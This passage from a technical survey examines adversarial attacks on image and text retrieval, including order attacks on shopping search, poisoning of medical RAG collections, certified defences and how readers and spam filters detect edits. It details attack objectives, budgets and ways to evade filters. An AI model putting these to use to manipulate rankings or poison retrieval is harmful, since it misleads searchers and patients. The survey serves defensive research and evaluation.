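The relative-order attack by Zhou and colleagues alters a query image so that several chosen products appear in an order the attacker specifies. The attacker could do this without intercepting anyone's search, by running a website that seems to advertise a popular product but shows altered pictures of it. A shopper who searches with one of these pictures would then see a competitor's product first.

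Number the k chosen products in the desired order, and let f(q′, cᵢ) be the distance between the altered query and product i, where a smaller distance means a higher rank. The white-box attack minimises

Σ max(0, f(q′, cᵢ) − f(q′, cⱼ)) + ξ × L,

where the sum covers every pair with i < j. Each term is zero when the pair is in the right order. L penalises chosen products that fall behind others, and ξ sets its weight. The attack takes 24 gradient steps of 1/255.

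For the black-box attack, Zhou and colleagues defined the short-range ranking correlation, a score that needs only the order of the top N results. A pair of products scores +1 if both are in the top N and in the desired order, and −1 otherwise. The score is the average over all k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so it ranges from −1 to 1. An unaltered query scores 0 on average when the desired order is random. If the whole list is visible, the score equals Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between two orderings.

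A missing product lowers the score a lot because every pair that includes it scores −1. Five products make ten pairs. If one product disappears and the other four are in perfect order, six pairs score +1 and four score −1, for an overall score of 0.2. If two disappear, the score can't exceed −0.4, which is worse than leaving the image alone.

Some orders are impossible at any budget. If one product's vector lies midway between two others, every query is at least as close to it as to one of them, so it can't come last of the three. Even a perfect attack would therefore average less than 1 over random orders.

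### Scores at four budgets

The table gives average scores for reordering the top five product photographs. NES and SPSA estimate gradients by trying small random changes.

| Attack | Visible results | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | All | 0.396 | 0.448 | 0.476 | 0.481 |
| NES | All | 0.254 | 0.283 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| NES | Top 50 | 0.247 | 0.283 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
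| NES | Top 5 | 0.185 | 0.139 | 0.076 | 0.030 |
| SPSA | All | 0.237 | 0.284 | 0.293 | 0.318 |
| SPSA | Top 50 | 0.241 | 0.287 | 0.297 | 0.303 |
| SPSA | Top 5 | 0.172 | 0.154 | 0.141 | 0.144 |

White-box scores rise with the budget and then level off. NES scores keep rising when the whole list is visible, peak at 4/255 when only the top 50 are visible, and fall from the start when only the top five are. NES at 16/255 left the five products at an average rank of about 1,280 when the whole list was visible. The score didn't penalise this, but the same movement puts the products outside a shorter visible list.

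The SPSA rows confirm that the fall comes from the search. With 50 visible results, SPSA improved slightly at each budget on the same model against which NES got worse. If an attack pushes all the chosen products out of the visible results, small further changes usually leave the score at −1, so the attacker can't tell which changes would help.

Missing products can't explain every drop in score at larger budgets. In attacks that used NES to reorder ten products with the whole list visible, the average score fell from 0.351 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.332 at 16/255. Each average covers 10,000 attacks, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

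Random search, a simpler attack, draws each pixel's change from the whole permitted range and keeps the best of 1,000 tries. With five visible results, its score fell from 0.148 at a budget of 2/255 to 0.026 at 16/255. Keeping the best try didn't prevent the fall, because a search at 16/255 almost never keeps every pixel's change within 2/255.

The white-box attack also gave an odd result on a model trained with the 2020 defence, scoring lower than on the undefended model at 2/255 (0.216 against 0.396) but higher at 16/255 (0.526 against 0.481). Zhou and colleagues say that steps of 1/255 can be too coarse to reorder products without scattering them. A defended model's vectors move less at each step, which may have given the attack finer control, so the higher score doesn't establish that the defence made the model weaker.

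### The test on a live shopping service

Zhou and colleagues ran 50 random-search attacks at each of five budgets to find a suitable one for JD SnapShop. They describe what usually happened to the five chosen products among the 50 visible results. The last column adds the highest score possible with that many of the chosen products still visible.

| Budget | What usually happened | Highest possible score |
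|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | The first product seldom moved and the others shifted slightly | 1 |
| 2/255 | Nearly all stayed visible and their order changed considerably | 1 |
| 4/255 | One to three stayed visible | −0.4 |
| 8/255 | At most one stayed visible | −1 |
| 16/255 | Almost all disappeared | −1 |

They concluded that 1/255 and 2/255 were the most suitable budgets. At larger values, the altered picture was too far from the original in the model's vector space for the service to retrieve the chosen products. The service was therefore highly sensitive to the larger changes, and an attacker using them would have succeeded in hiding those products.

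These observations are qualitative, with no average score or count of missing products for each budget. They also come only from random search, which doesn't use the results of earlier tries. SPSA performed better than random search at large budgets in the laboratory and might have done so here.

Zhou and colleagues then used SPSA at 1/255 for quantitative tests. In one demonstration, 200 queries put five garments in exactly the requested order. Over 200 attacks with random orders of ten products and 100 queries each, the average score was 0.187. Changes of 1/255 had less effect on Microsoft's Bing Visual Search, possibly because it processes uploaded images differently. They therefore used 8/255 there, a budget that had made products disappear from the other service's results. Over 105 attacks on five products, the average score was 0.452.

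### Poisoned medical images

In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added altered images with misleading reports to collections that AI systems consult to answer medical questions. The attacker doesn't know the future queries. The attack groups a sample of the collection into 40 clusters, then alters one image per cluster to move its vector towards the cluster's centre. The attack succeeds if a poisoned image appears among the top results.

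Yang and colleagues found that attack success on five datasets rose with the pixel budget and then levelled off, and they describe no later decline. They present the curves only as graphs and chose 16/255 as a moderate default. At that budget, with chest X-rays and a CLIP retriever, a poisoned image ranked first for 32.6% of queries and in the top five for 75.9%. If 16/255 is on the flat part of the curve, success levelled off well below 100%.

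The cluster centres probably explain this. They stand in for the unknown queries, so once an image's vector is close to its centre, further pixel changes won't bring it nearer to queries elsewhere. Adding more poisoned images covers more of those queries, and success approached 100% when they made up 8% of the collection. Similarly, extra passages can help a text attacker when extra tokens don't. Unlike the order attack, this attack doesn't have to keep several products visible, so moving an image further towards its target is less likely to backfire.

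The default budget of 16/255 is high compared with similar work. *DSPrompt* (2026), a study of defences against poisoned images, calls 16/255 a deliberately strong budget because many attacks use 8/255. It also tests an attack with no limit except the valid pixel range. *HV-Attack* (2025), which alters the images given to a similar system, was already effective at a budget of 8, and every retrieval measure worsened as the budget grew.

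Yang and colleagues describe their altered images as clinically indistinguishable from ordinary ones, while Zhou and colleagues found changes of 16/255 relatively visible in product photographs. Yang and colleagues asked two medical doctoral students to pick out the altered reports, but didn't run the same test on the images.

### Which lessons apply to text

A limited result list also affects text ranking. If a dense retriever drops a document after an edit, a re-ranker's score can't bring it back, just as it can't bring back a product that has left the top 50. The difference between NES and SPSA is also relevant to text, since an evaluator can check a falling curve for either kind of input by trying a second search method.

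An attacker can adjust the budget smoothly only if the input is continuous. If changing an image by 4/255 pushes products out of view, the attacker can halve the change and try again. A text attacker can't insert half a word, so if a single inserted word moves a document too far from the query, the attacker has to try a different word or position. With longer edits, the attacker can undo replacements, but only one whole word at a time. The image budgets don't transfer to text either, because no number of words corresponds to 2/255.

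## Guarantees and defences that hold up to a stated budget

When an attack fails, a stronger attack might still succeed within the same budget. A certificate rules this out by proving that no permitted change up to a stated size can cause a specified ranking failure. Two defences for text rankers, CertDR and RobustMask, aim to provide certificates. Both score many random variations of each document and rank documents by their average scores, which limits the effect of a few edits.

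### Certified top-K robustness

*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gave the first guarantee of this kind for classifiers, covering whether a label stays among the k most likely. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, adapted the idea to search. Let d be a document of M words, and let S(d, δ) contain every version that replaces at most δM of them with synonyms from a fixed list. A ranker is certified top-K robust for a query q if

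Rank(q, d′) > K for every d outside the top K and every d′ in S(d, δ).

The proof shows that no edited document can outscore the one ranked Kth, so the guarantee holds even if attackers edit several lower-ranked documents at once. It doesn't cover edits to documents in the top K, such as an attempt to demote one.

Because a larger δ permits every edit that a smaller one does, the certified share of queries for a fixed ranker can only fall as δ grows. Suppose that an attack succeeds on a query when it brings any outside document into the top K. At each budget,

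measured attack success ≤ worst-case success ≤ 1 − certified share.

A real attack gives a lower limit on the share of queries that are vulnerable, and the certificate gives an upper limit, provided that both use the same ranker, queries, goal and permitted edits. A query without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the proof may be too weak to cover it.

### CertDR

CertDR, the method that Wu and colleagues introduced, works in five steps:

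1. It gives each word a set of close synonyms, chosen by the similarity of their word vectors.
2. It makes random copies of the document, replacing each word with a random member of its set.
3. It averages the ranker's scores for the copies, each between 0 and 1, to get a smoothed score f̄(q, d).
4. It calculates the most that permitted edits could raise this average.
5. It certifies the list if the gap between the smoothed scores in places K and K + 1 is larger than this possible rise for every document outside the top K.

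The fourth step depends on how much the synonym sets overlap. If an attacker replaces "helpful" with "useful", the random copies now draw from the set for "useful". Where the two sets share members, the original and edited documents can produce the same copies, which get the same scores. Only the other copies can change the average. At worst, the ranker gives 0 to the copies that only the original can produce and 1 to those that only the edited version can produce. This gives

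f̄(q, d′) ≤ min(f̄(q, d) + o(d), 1),

where o(d) is 1 minus the product of the overlaps for the δM words with the smallest overlaps. A word's overlap is the smallest share of its set that it has in common with the set of any of its synonyms.

If every word has an overlap of 0.99, the possible rise is 0.01 for one changed word, 0.05 for five, 0.18 for twenty and 0.44 for all 58 words of an average MS MARCO passage. A certificate that allows changes to every word therefore needs most words to have overlaps very close to 1. Wu and colleagues prove that no smaller bound is possible without more information about the ranker, but a particular ranker may be much more robust than the bound implies.

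They tested only δ = 1, where the attacker may replace every word that has a synonym. Their certified rates therefore vary with K, not with the budget. The table shows what share of 200 queries they certified for a BERT re-ranker.

| K | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% |

The rate for passages doubles between K = 4 and K = 5. Wu and colleagues explain that the fifth passage could often overtake the fourth, while passages below fifth place could not easily enter the top five. A certificate at one K therefore doesn't imply one at a larger or smaller K.

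Sampling error limits the rates further. With 1,000 random copies per document, the error in the measured gap is up to 0.086 at 95% confidence, so the gap must exceed the possible rise by at least that much. The gaps in a list add up to at most 1, so no more than 11 of them can exceed 0.086. A list of 100 candidates can therefore be certified for at most 11 values of K, even if its documents contain no replaceable words.

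The averaging also makes ordinary search results worse. On MS MARCO documents, MRR@10 fell from 0.443 to 0.364, and to 0.226 when the researchers didn't train the ranker on randomly altered documents. Averaging also takes more computation, since scoring 100 candidates with 1,000 copies each requires 100,000 runs of the ranker per query instead of 100.

### Certificates and a real attack on the same lists

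CertDR's results for passages show how a certificate and a high attack success rate can both be correct. At K = 5, Wu and colleagues certified 30 of 200 lists (15.0%), so synonym changes could move a passage into the top five in at most 85.0% of the lists.

They then ran PRADA on the certified lists, and it raised 57.4% of its targets. If it attacked nine passages per list, as in its original test, it raised 155 of 270. PRADA's limit of 20 words is well within the certificate's budget, so if both use the same synonyms, none of those 155 passages should have reached the top five. Those passages could still have climbed from place 60 to place 20, for example, and PRADA's success rate counts any rise.

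To find a lower limit on worst-case success to go with the 85.0% upper limit, an evaluator would therefore need to count the lists on which PRADA put at least one passage into the top five, rather than use the 57.4%. If it did so on 50 of the 200 lists, worst-case success would lie between 25% and 85%, so the ranker could be either fairly robust or very weak.

### RobustMask

CertDR's guarantee fails if the attacker uses a word outside its synonym lists. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) proposes hiding words with mask tokens instead of replacing them with synonyms. The method makes copies of a document, masks a fixed share of the words in each at random, and averages the ranker's scores for the copies. BERT's original training used the same mask token, so the ranker needs less adjustment than it does for random synonyms.

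If a copy hides every word that the attacker changed, it is identical to a copy of the original. For a document of T words with R changed and k left visible, the chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, had proved for text classifiers that the edits can change the average by at most β × Δ. Here β is the average output for copies of the edited text that show a changed word. Since β can't exceed 1, Δ alone is always a safe bound. The table shows Δ for a 58-word passage, which is the score gap that a ranker would need for a certificate with β = 1.

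| Words masked | Words visible | 1 word changed | 3 words changed (5%) | 17 words changed (29%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41 | 0.71 | 0.98 | Over 0.99 |
| 60% | 23 | 0.40 | 0.79 | Over 0.99 |
| 90% | 6 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

More masking makes it easier to certify a given gap, but it also leaves the ranker with less of the passage to score, which may make the gaps smaller. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, heavier masking meant that a smaller share of queries received certificates, but those certificates covered larger edits. A percentage budget is also harder to certify for longer texts. In a 1,000-word document, 5% is 50 words, and even with 90% masking, fewer than one masked copy in 200 would hide all of them.

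The formula in the RobustMask paper doesn't give a valid guarantee. It multiplies β × Δ by 1/C(T, k), the probability of drawing one particular mask, although Δ already accounts for the chance of each mask. Suppose a document has two words, each masked copy shows one of them, and the ranker gives 0 to either original word and 1 to a word chosen by the attacker. Replacing one word raises the average score from 0 to 0.5. The bound by Zeng and colleagues is exactly 0.5, but RobustMask's formula gives 0.25.

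For a 58-word passage with 60% masking, the extra factor divides the bound by about 9 × 10^15. Almost any positive gap would then be enough to certify robustness to changes in every word. The paper reports much smaller certified edits, so its experiments probably used a different calculation. The paper also estimates β by sampling which positions an attacker might change, without searching for the most damaging replacement words, so the estimate could be too low.

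The paper's certified rates are therefore better read as estimates than as proofs. Liu and colleagues report certificates for more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of their words. They also compare their top-ten certified rate of 58% with CertDR's 9.5%, but the two rates use different budgets. CertDR's rate covers synonym changes to every word, while RobustMask's covers any replacement of a limited number of words. In text classification, Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the news articles they tested against changes to any five words, and more than half of the film-review sentences against changes to any two.

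RobustMask loses less ranking quality than CertDR. On MS MARCO passages, 60% masking lowered MRR@10 from 34.3 to 34.1 on a 100-point scale, compared with 31.9 for CertDR. Results changed little between 50, 100 and 200 copies per document. Even 50 copies require 50 times as many ranker runs, although a system can process them in parallel. Certification takes more computation. To check their estimate of β, Liu and colleagues used 500 sets of changed positions with 1,000 masks each, or up to half a million masked texts for one document and edit size.

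### Attacks on masked rankers

Liu and colleagues also ran four attacks that changed at most 5% of each text, using queries from the 2019 TREC track. The table gives the attacks' success rates for the top ten. Liu and colleagues label these figures defence success rates in their captions but treat them as attack success rates in their discussion, which fits the high values for the undefended ranker.

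| BERT re-ranker | Query terms | Semantic collision | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| 30% masked | 64.3% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| 60% masked | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| 90% masked | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

Heavier masking reduced the success of nearly every attack. The percentages are consistent with only 41 or 42 attempts per cell, so one attempt changes a rate by about 2.4 points. With 90% masking, none of the four attacks succeeded against BGE, a dense retriever. That alone doesn't show that the defence is useful, because a ranker that ignored the text would also resist every edit, and the paper's comparison of ranking quality doesn't include a masked version of BGE.

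At the 5% budget, PRADA succeeds 33.3% of the time with 60% masking, so the worst-case success rate is at least that high. Certificates for changes to 30% of the words would also cover 5%. If the 20% certified rate were valid and applied to the same ranker and queries, the worst-case rate would be between 33% and about 80%. The paper's introduction gives a much lower figure for PRADA, a fall from 57.4% to 16.7%, but 16.7% does not appear in its attack tables. The 57.4% is CertDR's rate for any rise in rank on certified lists, so it measures a different outcome.

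### A certificate for image search

*RetrievalGuard* (2022) applies the same approach to images by adding random noise to each pixel and averaging the resulting vectors. It certifies that the nearest result will still show the right kind of item when the change to the image has a Euclidean length below

r = 2σ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + m/8).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and m is the margin by which the nearest correct image is closer than the nearest wrong one. The formula assumes vectors of length at most 1. More noise makes it possible to certify larger changes but lowers accuracy on small ones.

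The margin can't exceed 2, so r can't exceed 1.35σ. The strongest noise in the experiments was σ = 1, which limits r to 1.35. In a 224 × 224 colour image, changing every value by 1/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.52, so the certificate can't fully cover even the smallest pixel budget used in the order attacks described earlier. It is also slow to compute, taking about three minutes per image with 100,000 noisy copies on one graphics processor.

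### Training with a fixed budget

Adversarial training makes a ranker less sensitive to attacks without proving anything about untested edits. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, introduced a version called PIAT that minimises

λ × L_nat + (1 − λ) × L_adv.

The first loss, L_nat, falls when the ranker puts relevant passages above irrelevant ones. The second, L_adv, falls when the ranker orders the candidates the same way before and after an attack on some of them. It needs no relevance labels, because the ranker's own order for the clean passages is the reference. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.5, giving the two losses equal weight.

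The training budget was 20 word substitutions per passage. The researchers attacked ten passages for each of 100,000 training queries, producing about a million altered passages. They then tested the BERT re-ranker with the same kind of attack on 1,000 other queries.

| Training | MRR@10 on clean passages | MRR@10 under attack | Passages raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
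| Random synonyms | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| PIAT (ListNet version) | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1% |

PIAT reduced attack success the most without lowering ranking quality on clean passages. Its theory bounds ranking errors using the worst edit within the budget, but training uses only edits that the attack finds, so a low training loss doesn't certify the ranker's robustness within that budget.

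The study reports no tests at any word limit other than the one used in training, so it doesn't show whether the protection would fade gradually or collapse at 40 words. It also covers only synonym attacks, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In the RobustMask paper, training BERT on examples from PAT lowered PRADA's top-ten success from 78.6% to 31.0%, but PAT's own success fell only from 29.3% to 26.8%. Protection can therefore carry over to other types of attack, but these results don't show how it would change with a larger budget.

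### Edits outside the certificate

CertDR covers only words in its synonym lists. Zeng and colleagues point out that a defender can't control the attacker's list, which may contain up to 50 synonyms for a word, and that attackers can also generate replacements with a language model or misspell words. RobustMask allows any replacement, including a rewrite that turns an irrelevant passage into a good answer. A certificate for large edits may therefore prove that the ranker fails to respond to real improvements.

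Neither method certifies ordinary insertions, because both count changes position by position in texts of equal length. Adding "best" to the start of "cheap flights to Rome" and cutting the last word gives "best cheap flights to", which differs from the original in all four positions. A 5% insertion can thus count as a change to almost the whole document. Liu and colleagues inserted text in this way for three of their four attacks, so the lower success of those attacks is an experimental result that the certificate does not guarantee.

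Both certificates also assume a fixed query and candidate list. If an edit brings a new document into the first stage's top 100, or an attacker publishes a new passage, the old certificate doesn't cover that text. Other methods address parts of this problem. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) defends the retrieval stage against poisoned passages and derives a sufficient condition for robustness. *PRA-RAG* (2026) works after retrieval and bounds how far poisoned passages can shift the combined meaning of the retrieved texts, but it doesn't focus on passages that give instructions to the language model.

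*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) sorts documents into "in", "maybe" and "out" according to how far their similarity scores lie from the retrieval threshold. It labels a document "in" or "out" only if that distance is more than twice the certified limit on how far permitted rewordings can move the text's vector. The guarantee covers only the types of rewording that the operator declared in advance.

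## What readers, spam filters and real competitors show about edit size

A word limit doesn't determine whether readers or automatic filters will notice an edit. A twenty-word edit that swaps in plausible synonyms uses the same budget as one that repeats the query over and over. Studies of human readers don't point to a fixed number of words at which edits become noticeable. Readers become more suspicious as an attack changes more of a short text, but the kind of edit often matters more than its size.

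### Can readers spot PRADA's edits?

Wu and colleagues took nine MS MARCO documents for each of 40 queries and made two altered versions of each document, one with PRADA's synonyms and one with repeated query terms. Three annotators read the 360 originals and 720 altered documents in mixed order. They rated the grammar from 1 to 5 and judged whether someone had attacked the text. In a separate round, they compared each altered document with its original and rated how well it kept the meaning, from 0 (unrelated) to 2 (completely consistent).

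The table gives the average ratings, with Fleiss' kappa in brackets. Kappa measures agreement between annotators and is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

| | Originals | PRADA | Repeated query terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 1 to 5 | 3.50 (0.37) | 3.23 (0.48) | 1.69 (0.18) |
| Share judged "not attacked" | 0.88 (0.48) | 0.85 (0.49) | 0.06 (0.65) |
| Meaning kept, 0 to 2 | – | 1.37 (0.41) | 0.43 (0.30) |

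Annotators accepted PRADA's documents almost as often as the originals, and with 360 documents in each group, the three-point gap could be due to chance. They rejected nearly all the documents with repeated query terms. However, Wu and colleagues describe the annotators' agreement for PRADA as moderate, with all kappas between 0.4 and 0.5.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of edit size. Repetition changed about three times as many words as PRADA, but it also put the same words next to each other again and again, which Wu and colleagues give as the reason people spotted it so easily. Separating the two causes would require annotators to read PRADA documents with, for example, 5, 15 and 50 replaced words.

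### What similarity scores miss

PRADA's ratings for preserving meaning are worse than its ratings for avoiding detection. An average of 1.37 out of 2 means that at least 31% of the judgements were below "completely consistent". Many readers therefore noticed a change in meaning when they could see the original, even though they wouldn't have suspected the altered document by itself.

These differences barely show in the automatic similarity scores. PRADA's documents averaged 0.95 and those with repeated query terms averaged 0.88. But human raters gave the repetitive documents an average of 0.43, so at least 57% of their judgements were in the lowest category, unrelated to the original. An evaluator who required an average similarity of 0.85 would have accepted both attacks.

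This is partly because the score compares whole documents. If an attack ruins one paragraph and leaves the rest unchanged, most of the text still matches, but a reader who reaches that paragraph has no reason to average it with the others.

Automatic grammar checks have similar limits. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) compared human judgements with those of LanguageTool, a grammar checker, on altered film and service reviews. The checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers who saw each altered text beside its original reported new errors in 40.6%.

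### A second study of the same attack

In the *EMPRA* study, Bigdeli and colleagues asked two annotators to judge MS MARCO passages altered by seven methods. They also counted the passages that a classifier flagged as unacceptable English.

| Text | Limit on the edit | Judged unmanipulated by annotators | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 50% | 22% |
| Synonyms (PRADA) | 20 replaced tokens | 42% | 69% |
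| Trigger words (Brittle-BERT) | Length of 12 | 47% | 94% |
| Trigger words (PAT) | Length of 12 | 55% | 53% |
| Connecting sentence (IDEM) | Length of 12 | 63% | 28% |
| Added sentence (EMPRA) | One sentence | 59% | 28% |
| Copied query | Length of the query | 50% | 53% |
| Rewriting by GPT-4 | None | 64% | 16% |

The annotators judged only half the originals genuine, compared with 88% in PRADA's own study. The 42% for PRADA is only eight points lower than the rate for the originals, so it looks less damning. Annotators who expect manipulation will see it in ordinary web text, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the rate for unaltered documents. The shorter texts may also have made PRADA easier to spot, because it changes a larger share of a passage than of a document.

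Agreement between the two annotators was often poor. Their kappa for manipulation was 0.29 on the originals and 0.01 on Brittle-BERT's passages, so the small differences between attacks in the human column are weak evidence.

The classifier's results differ much more. Brittle-BERT, PAT and IDEM had the same length limit, but the classifier flagged 94% of Brittle-BERT's passages and only 28% of IDEM's, not far above the 22% of originals it flagged by mistake. GPT-4 had no word limit and could rewrite the whole passage, yet the classifier flagged its versions less often than the originals. A large edit can therefore be harder to detect than a small one if it reads well.

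### Suspicion and the share of words changed

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested edit size directly, with 378 readers and nine word-replacement attacks. The attacks altered reviews of at most 50 words to make a classifier mistake positive reviews for negative ones or the reverse. Each reader judged altered reviews with different shares of replaced words, up to 40%, or about 20 words in the longest reviews.

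Readers suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts and 21.4% of the originals. When told how many words the attack had replaced, they correctly identified 52.4% of those words. The researchers deliberately included a wide range of edit sizes, so the 60.3% average doesn't estimate how often readers would notice an attack that normally changes only a few words.

As the share of changed words rose, readers became more suspicious and the texts became less clear. The paper graphs these trends but doesn't give a rate for each edit size. Some of the rise in suspicion may come from the mix of attacks. Two of the nine, FGA and IGA, never changed more than 20% of a text, and readers suspected FGA least, at 46.5%. Its absence from the larger edits would raise average suspicion there even if edit size had no effect on readers.

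The paper also reports that readers found fewer grammar errors in texts with more replacements, while LanguageTool found more. The readers' answers may have been recorded the wrong way round. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the researchers counted "yes" as an error, correcting this would reverse the trend and bring it into line with LanguageTool. The figures for individual attacks fit this explanation. Readers supposedly found errors most often in texts from an attack called CLARE (53.8%), but when they could see the originals, they reported new errors less often for CLARE than for any other attack (16.4%).

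Edit size had no measurable effect on whether readers still saw the same opinion in the review. Ten careful synonyms may leave praise intact, but one badly chosen word can turn it into criticism. Readers assigned the correct label to 88.8% of originals and 71.9% of altered texts. For CLARE and another attack, BAE, the rate was 55.4%, close to guessing, while for IGA it was 87.5%.

These results don't transfer directly to search, because ranking attacks usually try to raise a document's position without reversing its opinion. Web documents are also much longer than 50 words, so readers have more text in which to find a mistake but may read each sentence less closely.

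### Stricter rules for meaning and grammar

How strictly a study limits changes in meaning can affect an attack's success rate as much as the word budget does. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two synonym attacks on text classifiers and found that 38% of the edits introduced grammatical errors. They then used human judgements to set higher minimum similarities between each word and its replacement, and between the original and edited sentences. With these limits and stricter grammar checks, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

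PRADA requires a minimum similarity of only 0.5 between a word and its synonym, so it may accept poor substitutes. In an example from the *EMPRA* study, PRADA replaced six words (14%) in a 43-word passage about prenatal vitamins. "Provider" became "purveyor", "minerals" became "metallurgical" and "taking" became "took", leaving the phrase "you are took". The attack counts as a success because the passage rose from 91st to 49th place.

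Morris and colleagues' result is now mainly a warning about synonym attacks. Attackers who write with a language model can pass a grammar check more easily. In the *EMPRA* study, GPT-4's versions scored 87 on Grammarly's quality scale, compared with 83 for the original passages and 52 for PRADA's versions. Stricter grammar rules would therefore remove most of PRADA's edits but few of GPT-4's. GPT-4 also moved 65.0% of passages ranked 51 to 100 into the top ten.

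### PRADA and a spam filter

Wu and colleagues also ran their altered documents through a filter that scores each page for term spam and flags pages above a threshold. They tested seven thresholds, from 0.080 down to 0.050, the strictest.

If an attack succeeds on a share S of documents and the filter catches a share D, the attack succeeds undetected on a share S × (1 − D), provided that success and detection are independent. The table applies this formula to the attacks' success rates, which are 93.1% for repeated query terms and 96.7% for PRADA.

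| Threshold | Repetition detected | Repetition succeeds undetected | PRADA detected | PRADA succeeds undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.080 (loosest) | 81.0% | 17.7% | 7.1% | 89.8% |
| 0.065 | 93.4% | 6.1% | 11.4% | 85.7% |
| 0.050 (strictest) | 99.4% | 0.6% | 19.2% | 78.1% |

Before filtering, the two attacks are 3.6 percentage points apart. At the loosest threshold, they are 72 points apart.

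The independence assumption could easily be wrong, because the documents with the most repeated query terms may be both the most likely to rise and the most likely to be scored as spam. But even without that assumption, PRADA would have a far higher rate of undetected success than repetition at the loosest threshold. If the filter caught as many successful attacks as possible, the rates would be 93.1 − 81.0 = 12.1% for repetition and 96.7 − 7.1 = 89.6% for PRADA. If it caught as few as possible, they would be 19.0% and 92.9%.

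The choice of filter matters more. This one checks for excessive use of particular terms, which repetition produces and synonym replacement avoids. The classifier in the *EMPRA* study detects bad English, and it flagged 69% of PRADA's passages. Wu and colleagues don't report how many unaltered documents their filter flags, so the false-positive rate at the strictest threshold is unknown.

*Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (2023) provides a dataset of original and altered MS MARCO passages for comparing detectors. The target passages were ranked 51 to 1,000, and each attack on the same query has a different target. The dataset omits relevance scores and ranks, so calculating how often attacks succeed undetected also requires running a ranking model on the passages.

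### How undetected success can peak

If longer edits are easier to detect, undetected success can be highest at a middle budget. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Words changed | Attack success | Detected | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% | 39% |
| 5 | 65% | 5% | 62% |
| 10 | 80% | 12% | 70% |
| 25 | 90% | 35% | 59% |
| 50 | 95% | 70% | 29% |

A larger edit helps the attacker only if it raises the success rate by a greater proportion than it lowers the share of documents that pass the filter. Going from 10 to 25 words raises success by an eighth, from 80% to 90%, but cuts the share that passes by about a quarter, from 88% to 65%. Edits of 10 words do more than twice as much undetected damage as edits of 50 words, even though 50-word edits have the highest success rate.

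As with other falling curves, the drop disappears if the attacker may stop early and knows to change only 10 words.

No experiment described here measures this whole curve for a ranking model. In their spam test, Wu and colleagues varied the filter's threshold but not the number of words. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that suspicion rises with edit size, but they studied classifiers. The curve may also have no peak for attackers who use a language model, since GPT-4's unlimited rewrites were the hardest edits for the *EMPRA* classifier to detect.

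### Edits that make a document more relevant

A larger budget also makes it harder to tell an attack from an improvement, because it leaves room to add a correct answer to the document. If an edit does this, the ranker should rank the document higher, but a test that counts every rise as a successful attack would record that as a failure.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the corresponding problem in classifiers, where a small change to the input alters its true label but the model's output stays the same. Some of these changes fooled models with proven robustness, because the proof guaranteed that the output wouldn't change even where human labellers said it should. The researchers also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples, which change the output but not the true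 label, made models less accurate on inputs whose true label had changed.

A ranker can fail by promoting a page because of a meaningless phrase or by ignoring a sentence that answers the query. Training that reduces the first failure may increase the second.

The vitamin passage from the *EMPRA* study shows how much successful edits can differ. The query is whether anyone can take prenatal vitamins, and the original passage, ranked 91st, doesn't answer this.

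| Edit | Words added | New rank | Effect on the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied query | 5 | 1 | Repeats the question without answering it |
| IDEM | 8 | 2 | Adds a confusing claim that children, not pregnant mothers, can't take the vitamins |
| EMPRA | 21 | 1 | Says that anyone can take them during pregnancy, and why |

The copied query adds no information for the reader, so the passage's rise in rank is clearly an error. EMPRA's sentence does address the question, although it covers only pregnancy and an attacker's medical advice may be wrong. An assessor could reasonably judge the passage with that sentence more relevant than the original. The attack success rate counts all three edits equally.

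Suppose one-word edits raise the rank of 50 out of 100 documents and make one of them truly more relevant, while fifty-word edits raise the rank of 90 and make 30 of them truly more relevant. The measured success rate increases from 50% to 90%. If the documents that became more relevant deserve their new ranks, the number of wrongly promoted documents increases only from 49 to 60.

Correcting for this requires judging relevance to the query, which the annotators in the PRADA and *EMPRA* studies didn't do. They rated grammar, fluency, signs of manipulation or similarity to the original. Similarity doesn't measure relevance, because a document can keep all of its original meaning and still gain a useful answer, or lose much of its meaning and remain just as irrelevant.

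### Competitions between human authors

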